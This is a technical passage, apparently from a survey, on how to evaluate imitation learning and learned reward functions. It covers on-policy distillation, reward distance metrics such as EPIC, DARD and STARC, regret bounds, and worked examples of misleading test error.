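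This helps explain why state divergence was the best proxy in Hussenot and colleagues' study. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their averages of any function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. If the reward depends only on the state and changes by at most L per unit of distance, the loss in return over T steps is therefore at most LT times the Wasserstein distance between the expert's and the learner's average state distributions.

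But the engineer has to choose the functions carefully. If she compares only joint angles, a policy that makes all the right movements with an empty gripper will match the expert perfectly, so she must also measure the ball's position. Information that only the expert had is harder to deal with. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) points out that nobody can calculate a moment that depends on a context missing from the data.

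### When the expert is another model

Most practical obstacles to asking the expert disappear when the expert is a computer model. In on-policy distillation, a small language model (the student) generates an answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time. A teacher model, usually larger, takes the student's text so far (the prefix) and gives probabilities for the next token. Training reduces the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. As in DAgger, the teacher labels states the student reached itself.

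*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) compares training runs that differ only in whether the student or the teacher wrote the prefixes. Student prefixes raised accuracy by 1.80 percentage points on average, and by 3.55 points after distillation on sequences of 4,096 tokens. They also require more computation, because the student must keep generating new text. Teacher prefixes can come from stored text, and in one comparison on mathematics problems, training with them reached 38–40% accuracy with much less computation.

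The teacher can always answer, but its answers may be less reliable on text it wouldn't have written. In *O²PD* (2026), the teacher solved 85.8% of a set of mathematics problems by itself and the student 73.8%. When the teacher continued solutions the student had begun, its accuracy fell as the student's part grew longer. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a marked drop in accuracy when the student's solution was leading to a wrong answer.

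Part of this drop is unavoidable, since even an excellent teacher may be unable to save a solution that has gone badly wrong. But unfamiliar text also seems to matter. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) kept the teacher fixed and varied only which model wrote the prefixes. The student learned best from prefixes the teacher had written, and prefixes from larger or stronger models gave worse results. A stronger model's text should contain fewer mistakes that the teacher can't recover from, so mistakes alone are unlikely to explain this. The problem also depends on the task. On web search and questions that require several facts, the teachers stayed reliable on the students' text, and training on it already worked well.

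Researchers have tried two kinds of remedy. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* uses the teacher's labels for the whole answer when the student succeeds, but only for the early part when it fails. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) first trains the teacher to complete the student's partial solutions correctly, then uses it for ordinary distillation.

The prefixes used for evaluation also have to be recent. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) measured the student's disagreement with its teacher on a fixed set of prefixes that the student had written before training. After 40 training steps, the average KL divergence had fallen from 0.774 to 0.448, but the student had become less likely to write 99.15% of those prefixes. The drop therefore doesn't show how closely the student matches the teacher on the text it now writes, where the divergence could be higher or lower than 0.448.

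Language models can reach hopeless states too. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that average KL divergence can be low even when solutions are wrong. Suppose a student makes one multiplication error in a 500-token solution and then reasons correctly from the wrong number. If the teacher's disagreement is 4 nats at the error and zero everywhere else, the average is only 0.008 nats per token, yet the final answer is wrong. In mathematics, an evaluator can detect the error by checking the answer.

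## Comparing a learned reward with the true one

Inverse reinforcement learning would give the engineer a reward function instead of a policy. If an evaluator also knew the true reward, checking the learned one would seem easy. Both functions assign a number to each transition (a state s, an action a and the next state s'), so the evaluator could subtract one number from the other.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, write the resulting distance as

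$$D_p(R,\hat R)=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\,\big|R(s,a,s')-\hat R(s,a,s')\big|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1 this is the L1 distance, the mean absolute error. With p = 2 it is the L2 distance, which gives large errors more weight. The maximum distance is the largest error on any single transition.

L1 and L2 are averages, so they depend on the coverage distribution 𝒟, which sets how much each transition counts. An evaluator might take transitions from the expert's demonstrations, take them from a policy that acts at random, or weight all transitions equally. Two rewards can be close under one choice of 𝒟 and far apart under another.

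### Different rewards, same behaviour

Multiplying a reward by ten multiplies every policy's return by ten, so the order of the policies stays the same. Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, is a less obvious change with the same property. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add the change in potential to the reward:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

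Here γ is the discount factor, so a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its value. A designer might use shaping to reward an arm for moving closer to the ball. Over a trajectory nearly all the added terms cancel, because the potential gained on entering a state is lost again on leaving it:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the trajectory starts, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount. If the task ends, the potential of the final state has to be zero. Otherwise, the leftover term depends on where and when the policy finished.

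Ng and colleagues also proved that for any other term, there is some reward and some environment in which adding the term makes every originally optimal policy suboptimal.

### A bonus for waiting

Suppose an agent stands next to a goal. At each time step it can wait or move onto the goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99, so an agent that waits n steps before moving has a return of 0.99ⁿ, and the best policy is to move immediately. The table compares three learned rewards with the true one, giving equal weight to waiting and moving.

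| Learned reward | L1 | L2 | Maximum | Best policy under it | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the true reward | 4.5 | 6.4 | 9 | Go at once | 1 |
| True reward, shaped with Φ = 5 next to the goal | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5 | Go at once | 1 |
| True reward, plus 0.02 for each step of waiting | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.02 | Wait forever | 0 |

Under the third reward, waiting forever is worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, while going at once is worth 1. Waiting n steps and then going is worth 2 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 2 minus the true return. This reward therefore reverses the order of all policies, even though its L2 distance from the true reward is 450 times smaller than that of the first reward, which does no harm. A waiting bonus below 0.01 would also do no harm.

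*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives a general version of this argument. The rewards εR and −εR rank policies in opposite orders, yet the L2 distance between them can be made arbitrarily small by shrinking ε.

The bonus is harmful here because reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent stops receiving it. If the agent instead received 0.02 at every step, before and after the goal, going straight to the goal would be worth 3 and waiting forever would be worth 2. Gleave and colleagues note that adding a constant to the reward never changes the optimal policy, but they assume a task that never ends. An evaluator can fit the waiting example into that theory by treating the end of the episode as a state that the agent never leaves and where the reward is always zero.

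### What a small error guarantees

A small maximum error does limit regret, the return lost under the true reward by optimising the learned one. If no reward is off by more than ε, no policy's return is off by more than ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ). The learned reward can undervalue the truly best policy by that much and overvalue the policy it favours by the same amount. Therefore

$$\text{regret}\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

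For the waiting bonus, the bound on regret is 2 × 0.02/0.01 = 4, which is too large to be useful when the highest possible return is 1. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.05, the error would have to stay below 0.00025 on every transition. Without discounting, the number of steps T replaces 1/(1 − γ) in the bound. For the engineer's arm, with a reward of 1 for success and 535 frames per attempt, the same guarantee would require an error below about 0.00005.

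An average error can replace ε only if the average covers the transitions that the policies make. If neither the best policy under the true reward nor the policy trained on the learned reward ever makes a transition more than K times as often as it appears in 𝒟, the regret is at most 2K × L1/(1 − γ). When waiting makes up half of all transitions in 𝒟, K is 2, L1 is 0.01 and the bound is again 4. When waiting makes up only 1%, L1 falls by a factor of 50 to 0.0002, but the agent still waits forever, so K rises to 100 and the bound stays at 4.

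An expert who always goes straight to the goal never waits, so the average error on transitions from its demonstrations is zero, and no finite K exists. This is a serious problem for anyone who measures errors on demonstrations, because training steers a policy towards transitions that the learned reward overvalues, and the expert may have avoided those transitions.

Coverage also limits how well anyone can learn a reward. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a worst-case lower bound on regret for problems with a given limit on their coverage coefficient. The bound applies even to a learner who knows the reference policy in advance.

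### Why demonstrations don't settle the reward

Even unlimited demonstrations wouldn't identify a single reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how much ambiguity remains, which depends on what the learner assumes about how the expert chooses actions.

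If the expert always takes the best action, the recordings show which action is best but not how much better it is than the others. For example, going straight to the goal is consistent with any waiting bonus below 0.01 and with any penalty for waiting.

A noisy expert reveals more about the reward. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the expert picks action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ\*(s,a)), where Q\* is the return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. With β = 100, an expert with the true reward would go 73% of the time, and one who also valued waiting at 0.005 per step would go 62% of the time. A learner that knows β could tell the two apart with enough recordings. Under this model, unlimited data determine the reward except for changes that don't affect the ranking of all policies.

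Real people don't choose by this formula. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that slightly wrong assumptions can lead to very wrong rewards. If the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, and actions affect what happens next, then the learned reward can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one on a distance scale from 0 to 1. This worst-case result doesn't show how large the error usually is.

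The ambiguity may not matter to someone who only wants to copy the expert, since, as Skalse and Abate point out, the inferred reward then only has to help with imitation. The ambiguity matters much more when the reward has to work in a new environment or describe what a person wants.

### EPIC: removing shaping and scale

Since harmless changes can make L2 large, Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance that ignores them. Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) first converts each reward to a standard form:

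$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

S and S' are states drawn independently at random, and A is a random action. Averaged over A and S', the term R(s,A,S') gives the typical reward for leaving s. Shaping that raises the potential of s lowers both this average and R(s,a,s') by the same amount, so subtracting the average from R(s,a,s') cancels the change. The term with s' cancels changes in the next state's potential in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

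The second stage computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over the coverage distribution, which removes the effect of scale, and converts it to a distance:

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Unrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71, so a value of 0.5 is closer to the value for unrelated rewards than to the value for equivalent ones.

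Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$\text{regret}\le\frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}$$

where K is the coverage factor from before and ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. The theorem shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does. As a certificate it is very weak, since the factor in front of the distance is at least 1,600 times the size of the reward when γ is 0.99.

Two simpler methods gave large distances between a pair of equivalent rewards on a toy task. Correlating the returns of whole episodes gave a distance of 0.56, because shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to each return and the episodes began in different states. Searching for the nearest equivalent reward under L^p gave 0.58. It also took 31 hours for a comparison that EPIC finished in under two.

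The main experiment used a maze in which a point has to get around a wall. The researchers trained several reward models, measured their EPIC distance from the true reward, and then trained a policy on each. The last column shows the return in a second maze with the wall moved.

| Reward | EPIC, random policy's transitions | EPIC, expert's transitions | EPIC, mixture | Return | Return, wall moved |
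|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage", built to fool the metric | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

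EPIC clearly separates the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones. Four rewards in two groups are too few to show whether it makes finer distinctions, but Gleave and colleagues report that distance and regret fell together while each reward model trained. Both bad rewards came from demonstrations, the only kind of data the engineer has. The adversarial method trained policies alongside those rewards, and these policies did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. The rewards were apparently sensible on the transitions those policies made, but not on the ones a new policy made.

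Mirage gives a higher reward than the true one at a false goal behind the wall and matches it everywhere else. The random policy seldom reaches the false goal and the expert has no reason to go there, so on their transitions Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any learned reward does. Mixing the two policies exposes the error because the expert gets around the wall and the random policy then strays from the route, which can lead to the false goal. To choose such a mixture, an evaluator needs some idea of where the reward might be wrong.

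EPIC also distinguishes between rewards that happen to produce the same behaviour in one environment. On a small grid, two rewards called Path and Cliff have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff takes a longer route to keep away from the drop.

### Transitions that can't happen

The standard form pairs states at random, so it evaluates the reward on many impossible transitions, such as a home robot jumping from one side of a room to the other. A learned reward's values on these transitions are arbitrary because its training data included none of them.

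The effect can be extreme in the waiting example if the agent can never leave the goal and all four pairs of states count equally. If the learned reward for going from the goal back to the start is 0, the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards is 0.02. If that reward is −1.98, the distance is 1. The agent behaves the same way in both cases because it can never make this transition. The theorem still holds when the distance is 0.02, because its upper bound on regret is then more than 100.

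Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replace most of the random states with states that could actually follow. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the environment to draw S' as a next state after s, and S'' as a next state after s':

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

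DARD's last stage is the same Pearson distance that EPIC uses. The DARD paper tests the method on a reward that equals a shaped version of the true one on possible transitions and is pure noise on impossible ones. In a task where an agent dodges bouncing balls, this reward's distance from the true one was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. A policy trained on it did as well as one trained on the shaped reward.

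The results for learned rewards, with transitions from a random policy, were:

| Task and reward | EPIC | DARD | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls, fitted to reward values | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing balls, learned from preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Robot arm, fitted to reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Robot arm, learned from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

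On the simulated arm, EPIC places the worse reward slightly closer to the true one. DARD ranks the two rewards correctly, but their distances differ by only 0.014, even though the worse reward loses more than half the return. On the expert's transitions, the two DARD distances were 0.184 and 0.251, so a DARD value means little unless the evaluator compares it with others computed on the same transitions.

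DARD is poorly suited to the engineer's arm. Wulfe and colleagues found that it becomes sensitive to noise when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, which happens when time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly with distance. At 30 frames per second, the arm hardly moves in one step.

Missing data can make reward distances unreliable even when the rewards have sensible values everywhere. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, take a grid of 100 cells, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. An agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. If the evaluator has recorded rewards only for those, she can't compute EPIC's averages properly. The paper proposes a distance called SRRD, which adds more averages to the standard form so that the errors from missing transitions tend to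 cancel. They report that SRRD was more robust than EPIC and DARD in tests that included StarCraft II and hospital records, and that it was better at recognising which agent a learned reward came from.

### STARC: bounds in both directions

Skalse and colleagues argue that a good distance should be small exactly when optimising the learned reward is safe. Their Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) is a family of distances with three steps:

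1. Canonicalise: replace each reward with one representative of all the rewards that differ from it only in harmless additions.
2. Normalise: divide by the size of the result, so that scale doesn't count.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

EPIC doesn't remove one kind of harmless addition, which redistributes reward among an action's possible next states without changing the expected reward. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both has the same expected value as a reward of 0 in one and 2 in the other. Skalse and Abate proved earlier that two rewards put all policies in the same order only if they differ by some combination of this redistribution, shaping and positive scaling.

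One way to canonicalise uses the value V^π(s), the expected return from state s under some fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random:

$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big]-V^\pi(s)$$

The advantage of action a is how much better it is to take a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. In the waiting example, if π waits or goes with equal probability, going is worth 0.0099 more than following π under the true reward, and waiting is worth 0.0099 less. With the bonus of 0.02, these two values swap. The normalised rewards are therefore opposites, and the STARC distance is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a bonus of 0.009, the distance would be 0. The calculation uses only transitions that can happen.

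STARC distances limit regret from above and below. Let d be the distance and let "range" mean the gap between the highest and lowest true return of any policy. Consider every pair of policies in which the learned reward rates the second at least as high as the first, and take the largest true loss from switching to the second. Then

$$L\cdot\text{range}\cdot d\;\le\;\text{largest loss}\;\le\;U\cdot\text{range}\cdot d$$

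for positive constants L and U. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. The constants depend on the environment, so there is no general threshold below which a reward is safe.

EPIC lacks both properties. Its bound grows with the size of the reward rather than with the range of returns. Shaping the true reward in the waiting example with a potential of 1,000 would make the bound hundreds of times weaker, although the returns of the best and worst policies would still differ by only 1. Two rewards can also have a positive EPIC distance even when they rank all policies identically in every environment. Wulfe and colleagues give no regret bound for DARD, and its last term can still involve impossible transitions.

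Part of this disagreement comes from different aims. Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance that also holds in unseen environments, and they point out that no such distance can bound regret from below. If actions have no effect on what happens, every policy gets the same return and regret is zero, however different the rewards are. Skalse and colleagues get their lower bound by fixing the environment, so an evaluator who moves the agent to another one has to recompute the distance. Fixing the environment seems reasonable for a robot that stays at one table.

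Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance that uses the formula above. Using L1 instead of L2 for the last two steps raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. EPIC's standard form combined with maximum norms had a correlation of only 0.052, so the choice of norm can matter more than the choice of standard form. All of these rewards were random functions, and the errors in learned rewards may be quite different.

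In a continuous task with a simulated arm, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples, on a scale with a maximum of 2:

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| Shaped version of it | 0.90 |
| Version with a second, less valuable target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Its negative | 1.71 |

The estimates are in the right order, but the one in the first row should be zero. The suggested explanation is that the noise in each sampled transition adds to the total instead of cancelling. An evaluator could use such estimates to rank several rewards, but not in the regret bound.

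Nyanhongo and colleagues object that computing a value function for STARC in a large environment takes an iterative procedure, which can require about as much computation as training a policy. Reward distances were partly meant to avoid that much computation. Skalse and colleagues had already argued that the procedure is feasible wherever reinforcement learning is, because the policy π stays fixed.

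### Comparing sets of rewards

Since many rewards fit the same expert, some theorists ask an algorithm for all of them. A reward is feasible if the expert's policy is optimal under it. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, describe the feasible set with a formula that turns any function V and any non-negative function A into a feasible reward. For an undiscounted episode, leaving out the time index, it is

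$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-A(s,a)\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{the expert never takes } a \text{ in } s]$$

The terms in V are a form of shaping, and A penalizes actions the expert wouldn't take. Setting both V and A to zero gives the zero reward.

An algorithm has to estimate this formula from data because the expert's behaviour and the environment's dynamics aren't known exactly. Zhao and colleagues put the same V and A into the true and estimated formulas and measure how much a policy's expected future reward differs under the two resulting rewards. The distance between the formulas is the largest such difference over all V and A. The Hausdorff distance, common in earlier work, matches each reward from one formula with the nearest reward from the other, and is never larger than this distance. Another earlier metric, from Lindner and colleagues, can be 0 when the new one is 1, because it doesn't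 properly account for errors in the estimated environment.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that a single estimated reward is safe to optimise if it never exceeds the true reward and the two give nearly the same value to some near-optimal policy. If the estimate undervalues the best policy under the true reward by at most ε, the policy trained on the estimate has an estimated return no more than ε below the best policy's true return. Its own true return is at least as high as its estimated return, because the estimate never overstates a reward, so it also falls short of the best policy's by at most ε.

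The same reasoning works with discounting. The waiting example shows what happens without the second condition. Both rewards give 1 to the policy that goes at once, so the distance along that policy is zero. But the learned reward for waiting is 0.02 too high, so the agent never goes. An algorithm can meet the second condition by giving low rewards to anything the data don't cover, which is called pessimism.

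### Only benchmarks have a true reward

L1, L2, EPIC, DARD, SRRD and STARC all compare the learned reward with the true one. The metrics for feasible sets instead need the expert's exact policy and the environment's exact dynamics. Researchers have this information when they built the environment, so they can use these distances to test which learning algorithms recover rewards well. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) notes that EPIC was typically used this way before that paper made it part of a training objective.

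Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks and suggest two partial remedies. One is to build a stand-in reward from a large amount of human data. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and the learned reward is within 0.03 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.08 of the true one. Someone still has to establish that the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward. The other remedy is to learn rewards by several methods and see which agree, because, they argue, a large cluster is more likely to be right. But methods trained on the same 200 demonstrations may well share the same mistake.

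Averaging several reward estimates into one doesn't always help. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), when the distance is convex, as most are, a single final estimate can do as well as a series of estimates did on average. The best-response distance isn't convex, and the paper's guarantee for a deterministic method under that distance is weaker by a factor equal to the number of actions.

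The engineer could treat "ball in the basket" as the true reward and label her recordings with it. She could then compare the learned reward with these labels along the operator's usual path, but she would miss a learned bonus for hovering above the ball if the operator never hovered there.

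## Judging a learned reward by the policy it produces

An evaluator can train a policy on the learned reward and measure the policy's regret under the true reward, rather than compare the two rewards directly. Without a true reward, the engineer can approximate this by counting the balls in the basket. The method requires a full run of reinforcement learning for every reward she tests, and the result also depends on factors other than the reward.

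### Regret, value difference and action agreement

In symbols, the regret, or policy suboptimality, of a trained policy π̂ is

$$\text{regret}(\hat\pi)=\max_\pi J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)$$

Arora and Doshi describe two other measures from the inverse reinforcement learning literature. Inverse learning error, a value difference, compares the trained policy with the expert state by state:

$$\mathrm{ILE}=\big\|V^{\pi_E}-V^{\hat\pi}\big\|_p$$

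V^π(s) is the expected true return of policy π from state s, and p sets how the differences combine. With p = ∞, only the largest difference counts. Action agreement is the share of demonstrated moments at which the trained policy picks the expert's action.

These measures can disagree completely. Suppose the expert always gets the ball into the basket, and three policies differ from it as follows:

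| Policy | Action agreement | Regret from the usual starts | Largest value difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes an obstacle on the other side | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| B never closes the gripper | 99.8% | 1 | 1 |
| C fails only when the ball lies at the table's edge | 100% | 0 | 1 |

Policy B disagrees with the expert in only one of 535 frames, but that is the frame where the gripper should close, so it never picks up the ball. Policy A disagrees in 40% of frames and still performs as well as the expert. Policy C shows no fault unless the ball starts at the edge, which never happened in the demonstrations. Regret misses this fault because it averages over the starting positions the evaluator chose, while the largest value difference includes it.

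Using value difference also assumes that the expert is a good baseline. Suppose the expert succeeds 70% of the time and the best possible policy 95%. A trained policy that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 60% of the time both differ from the expert by 0.10, but their regrets relative to the best policy are 0.15 and 0.35. The formula ignores the sign of the difference, so it counts doing better than the expert as an error. Reporting a percentage of the expert's score keeps the sign, but 100% then means only that the policy performs as well as the expert who made the recordings.

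### Return and success

Suppose the task is to insert a plug, and the true reward is 0.9 for bringing the plug to the socket and 0.1 for pushing it in.

| Policy | Return | Regret | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reaches the socket, never inserts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Finishes 80% of the time, otherwise does nothing | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |

The policy with the lower regret never completes the task. A policy with a return of 0.9 can have any success rate from 0% to 90%, so the evaluator can't determine the success rate from the return.

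The return and the success rate can rank policies differently because the arm keeps the reward for approaching even when it fails to insert the plug. If the designer had written the 0.9 as potential-based shaping, with a potential of zero at the end of the attempt, the arm would lose the 0.9 whether or not it inserted the plug. The return would then be 0.1 times the success rate, so the two measures would rank all policies in the same order.

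### Finding out what went wrong

When a policy trained on a learned reward fails, the reward may be wrong, or the training may have failed to optimise it. Write Ĵ for return under the learned reward. Then

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi_E)-\hat J(\pi_E)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi_E)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The outer brackets measure the learned reward's error in scoring the expert and the trained policy. The middle bracket measures how far the trained policy falls short of the expert under the learned reward. The engineer can calculate it without the true reward by scoring her demonstrations and the policy's rollouts with the learned reward.

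Suppose the demonstrations always succeed and have an average learned return of 0.90. If the trained policy succeeds 10% of the time with an average learned return of 0.95, the learned reward scores a mostly failing policy above successful demonstrations, and more training won't help. If the policy succeeds 20% of the time with an average learned return of 0.30, training hasn't found behaviour as good as the demonstrations. Hussenot and colleagues found learned return a poor guide for choosing between runs, but each of their runs had its own changing reward, whereas here one fixed reward scores both the policy and the demonstrations.

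The split doesn't completely separate problems with the reward from problems with training. A reward can have the right optimum but give so little guidance that ordinary training never finds it. The middle bracket would then be large, even though a different reward with the same optimum might have solved the problem.

The planning horizon is part of the optimiser too. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that uses a discount factor γ below the true one, γ₀, both to infer the reward and to optimise it. With N recorded state-action pairs and rewards of up to R_max, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the loss in value is at most

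$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S||\Pi_\gamma|}{2\delta}}+\frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}$$

|S| is the number of states and Π_γ is the set of policies that could be optimal at that discount factor. The first term is the error in estimating the reward from limited data, and it grows with γ because a longer horizon allows more complicated policies. The second is the cost of planning too short-sightedly. If γ₀ is 0.99, raising γ from 0.90 to 0.98 cuts the second term from 90R_max to 50R_max but multiplies the factor in front of the square root by 25.

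The highest possible return is only 100R_max, so we can learn little from the bound about any particular reward. The bound does explain why Xu and colleagues often got better policies with a horizon shorter than the true one when data were scarce. Evaluators who optimise the same learned reward with different horizons may therefore judge it differently.

### Training a new policy somewhere else

A main reason for learning a reward is to reuse it in new conditions, so a natural test is to train a new policy on it in those conditions. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports such tests. Its method improves a policy on the current reward by reinforcement learning, then adjusts the reward so that the improved policy's actions come closer to the expert's. The paper compares this method with maximum-entropy methods, which learn to reward states on the expert's path more than other states.

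In the simplest task, a point has to move to the centre of a plane. Four demonstrations approach the centre from different sides, forming an X. The table gives the final squared distance from the goal, so lower is better.

| Method | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, same starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
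| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| Exact maximum entropy | – | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Guided cost learning produced a perfect policy, but the reward it learned couldn't be used to train another one, even from the same starting positions. The policy and the reward had changed together during training, and the final reward no longer contained what the policy had learned earlier. A policy's success is therefore weak evidence about the quality of a reward trained alongside it.

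AIRL's result shows how much the judgement of a learned reward depends on the optimiser. The reward was high along the arms of the X and uniformly low elsewhere, so a policy that started between the arms had no signal showing which way to move. After 5 million steps of training, the average squared distance to the goal was 0.53, though this figure is very uncertain, with three runs and a standard error of 0.78. After 15 million steps it was 0.08. The policy eventually found the goal, where the reward was also high because all the demonstrations end there. BC-IRL's reward was shaped like a bowl around the goal, and a policy trained on it needed fewer than 5 million steps.

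In a second test, a simulated seven-joint arm had to bring its gripper within 10 cm of a target. The 100 demonstrations had targets inside a cube with sides of 20 cm. The new targets came from larger cubes:

| Side of the cube | New policy on BC-IRL's reward | New policy on AIRL's reward | Cloned policy, no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 35% |

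Policies trained on the two rewards had success rates of 100% and 96% in the original cube, so a test there would have found almost no difference. In the largest cube, where only about 5% of the targets lie inside the original one, the success rates differ by 42 percentage points.

Szot and colleagues conclude that transferring a reward works better than transferring a policy. This holds for their own method, but in the largest cube AIRL's reward did no better than plain cloning. The comparison also favours rewards, because the new policies were trained in the new setting and the cloned ones weren't.

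### Why low test error doesn't ensure low regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and colleagues, is about the gap between a learned reward's error on held-out data and the regret of the resulting policy. Measuring that error would avoid all this training, but it is usually not enough to judge the policy. Two short arguments show why, and when it is enough.

Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the average absolute error of the learned reward over a test distribution 𝒟 of states and actions. If 𝒟 gives every possible pair a probability of at least m, no single pair can be off by more than ε/m, because that error alone would push the average above ε. The bound for a maximum error then gives

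$$\text{regret}\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{m(1-\gamma)}$$

A small enough test error guarantees low regret for any test distribution that covers every state-action pair, but the required error can be very small. With 10,000 equally likely pairs and γ = 0.99, keeping regret below 1% of the highest possible return requires an average error of at most 0.0000005.

Now suppose the error bound ε is fixed first, and a bad policy visits only state-action pairs whose total probability in 𝒟 is below ε. A learned reward that is 1 on those pairs and exactly right everywhere else has a test error below ε. The bad policy is optimal under this learned reward because it collects 1, the maximum, at every step. Its regret under the true reward can be as large as the task allows.

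$$\mathcal D(\text{pairs used by the bad policy})<\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;\text{error}<\varepsilon\text{ is compatible with that policy's regret}$$

The two results don't conflict, because how small the error must be depends on how little probability 𝒟 gives its least likely pairs. The coverage factor K from the bounds on reward distance can be much smaller than 1/m, but the evaluator can't know K until they see which pairs the trained policy visits.

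It is hard to choose test data that avoid this problem in a large environment. Suppose the true reward is 1 for every frame in which the ball is in the basket and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the arm can hover in any of 100 separate places, and can reach each of them sooner than it can get the ball into the basket. However the engineer spreads her test data, at least one of these places gets 1% of it or less. If the learned reward is wrong only there, giving 1 instead of 0, its test error is at most 0.01. The policy trained on it moves the arm to that place and keeps it there, because going for the ball would mean giving up reward on the way.

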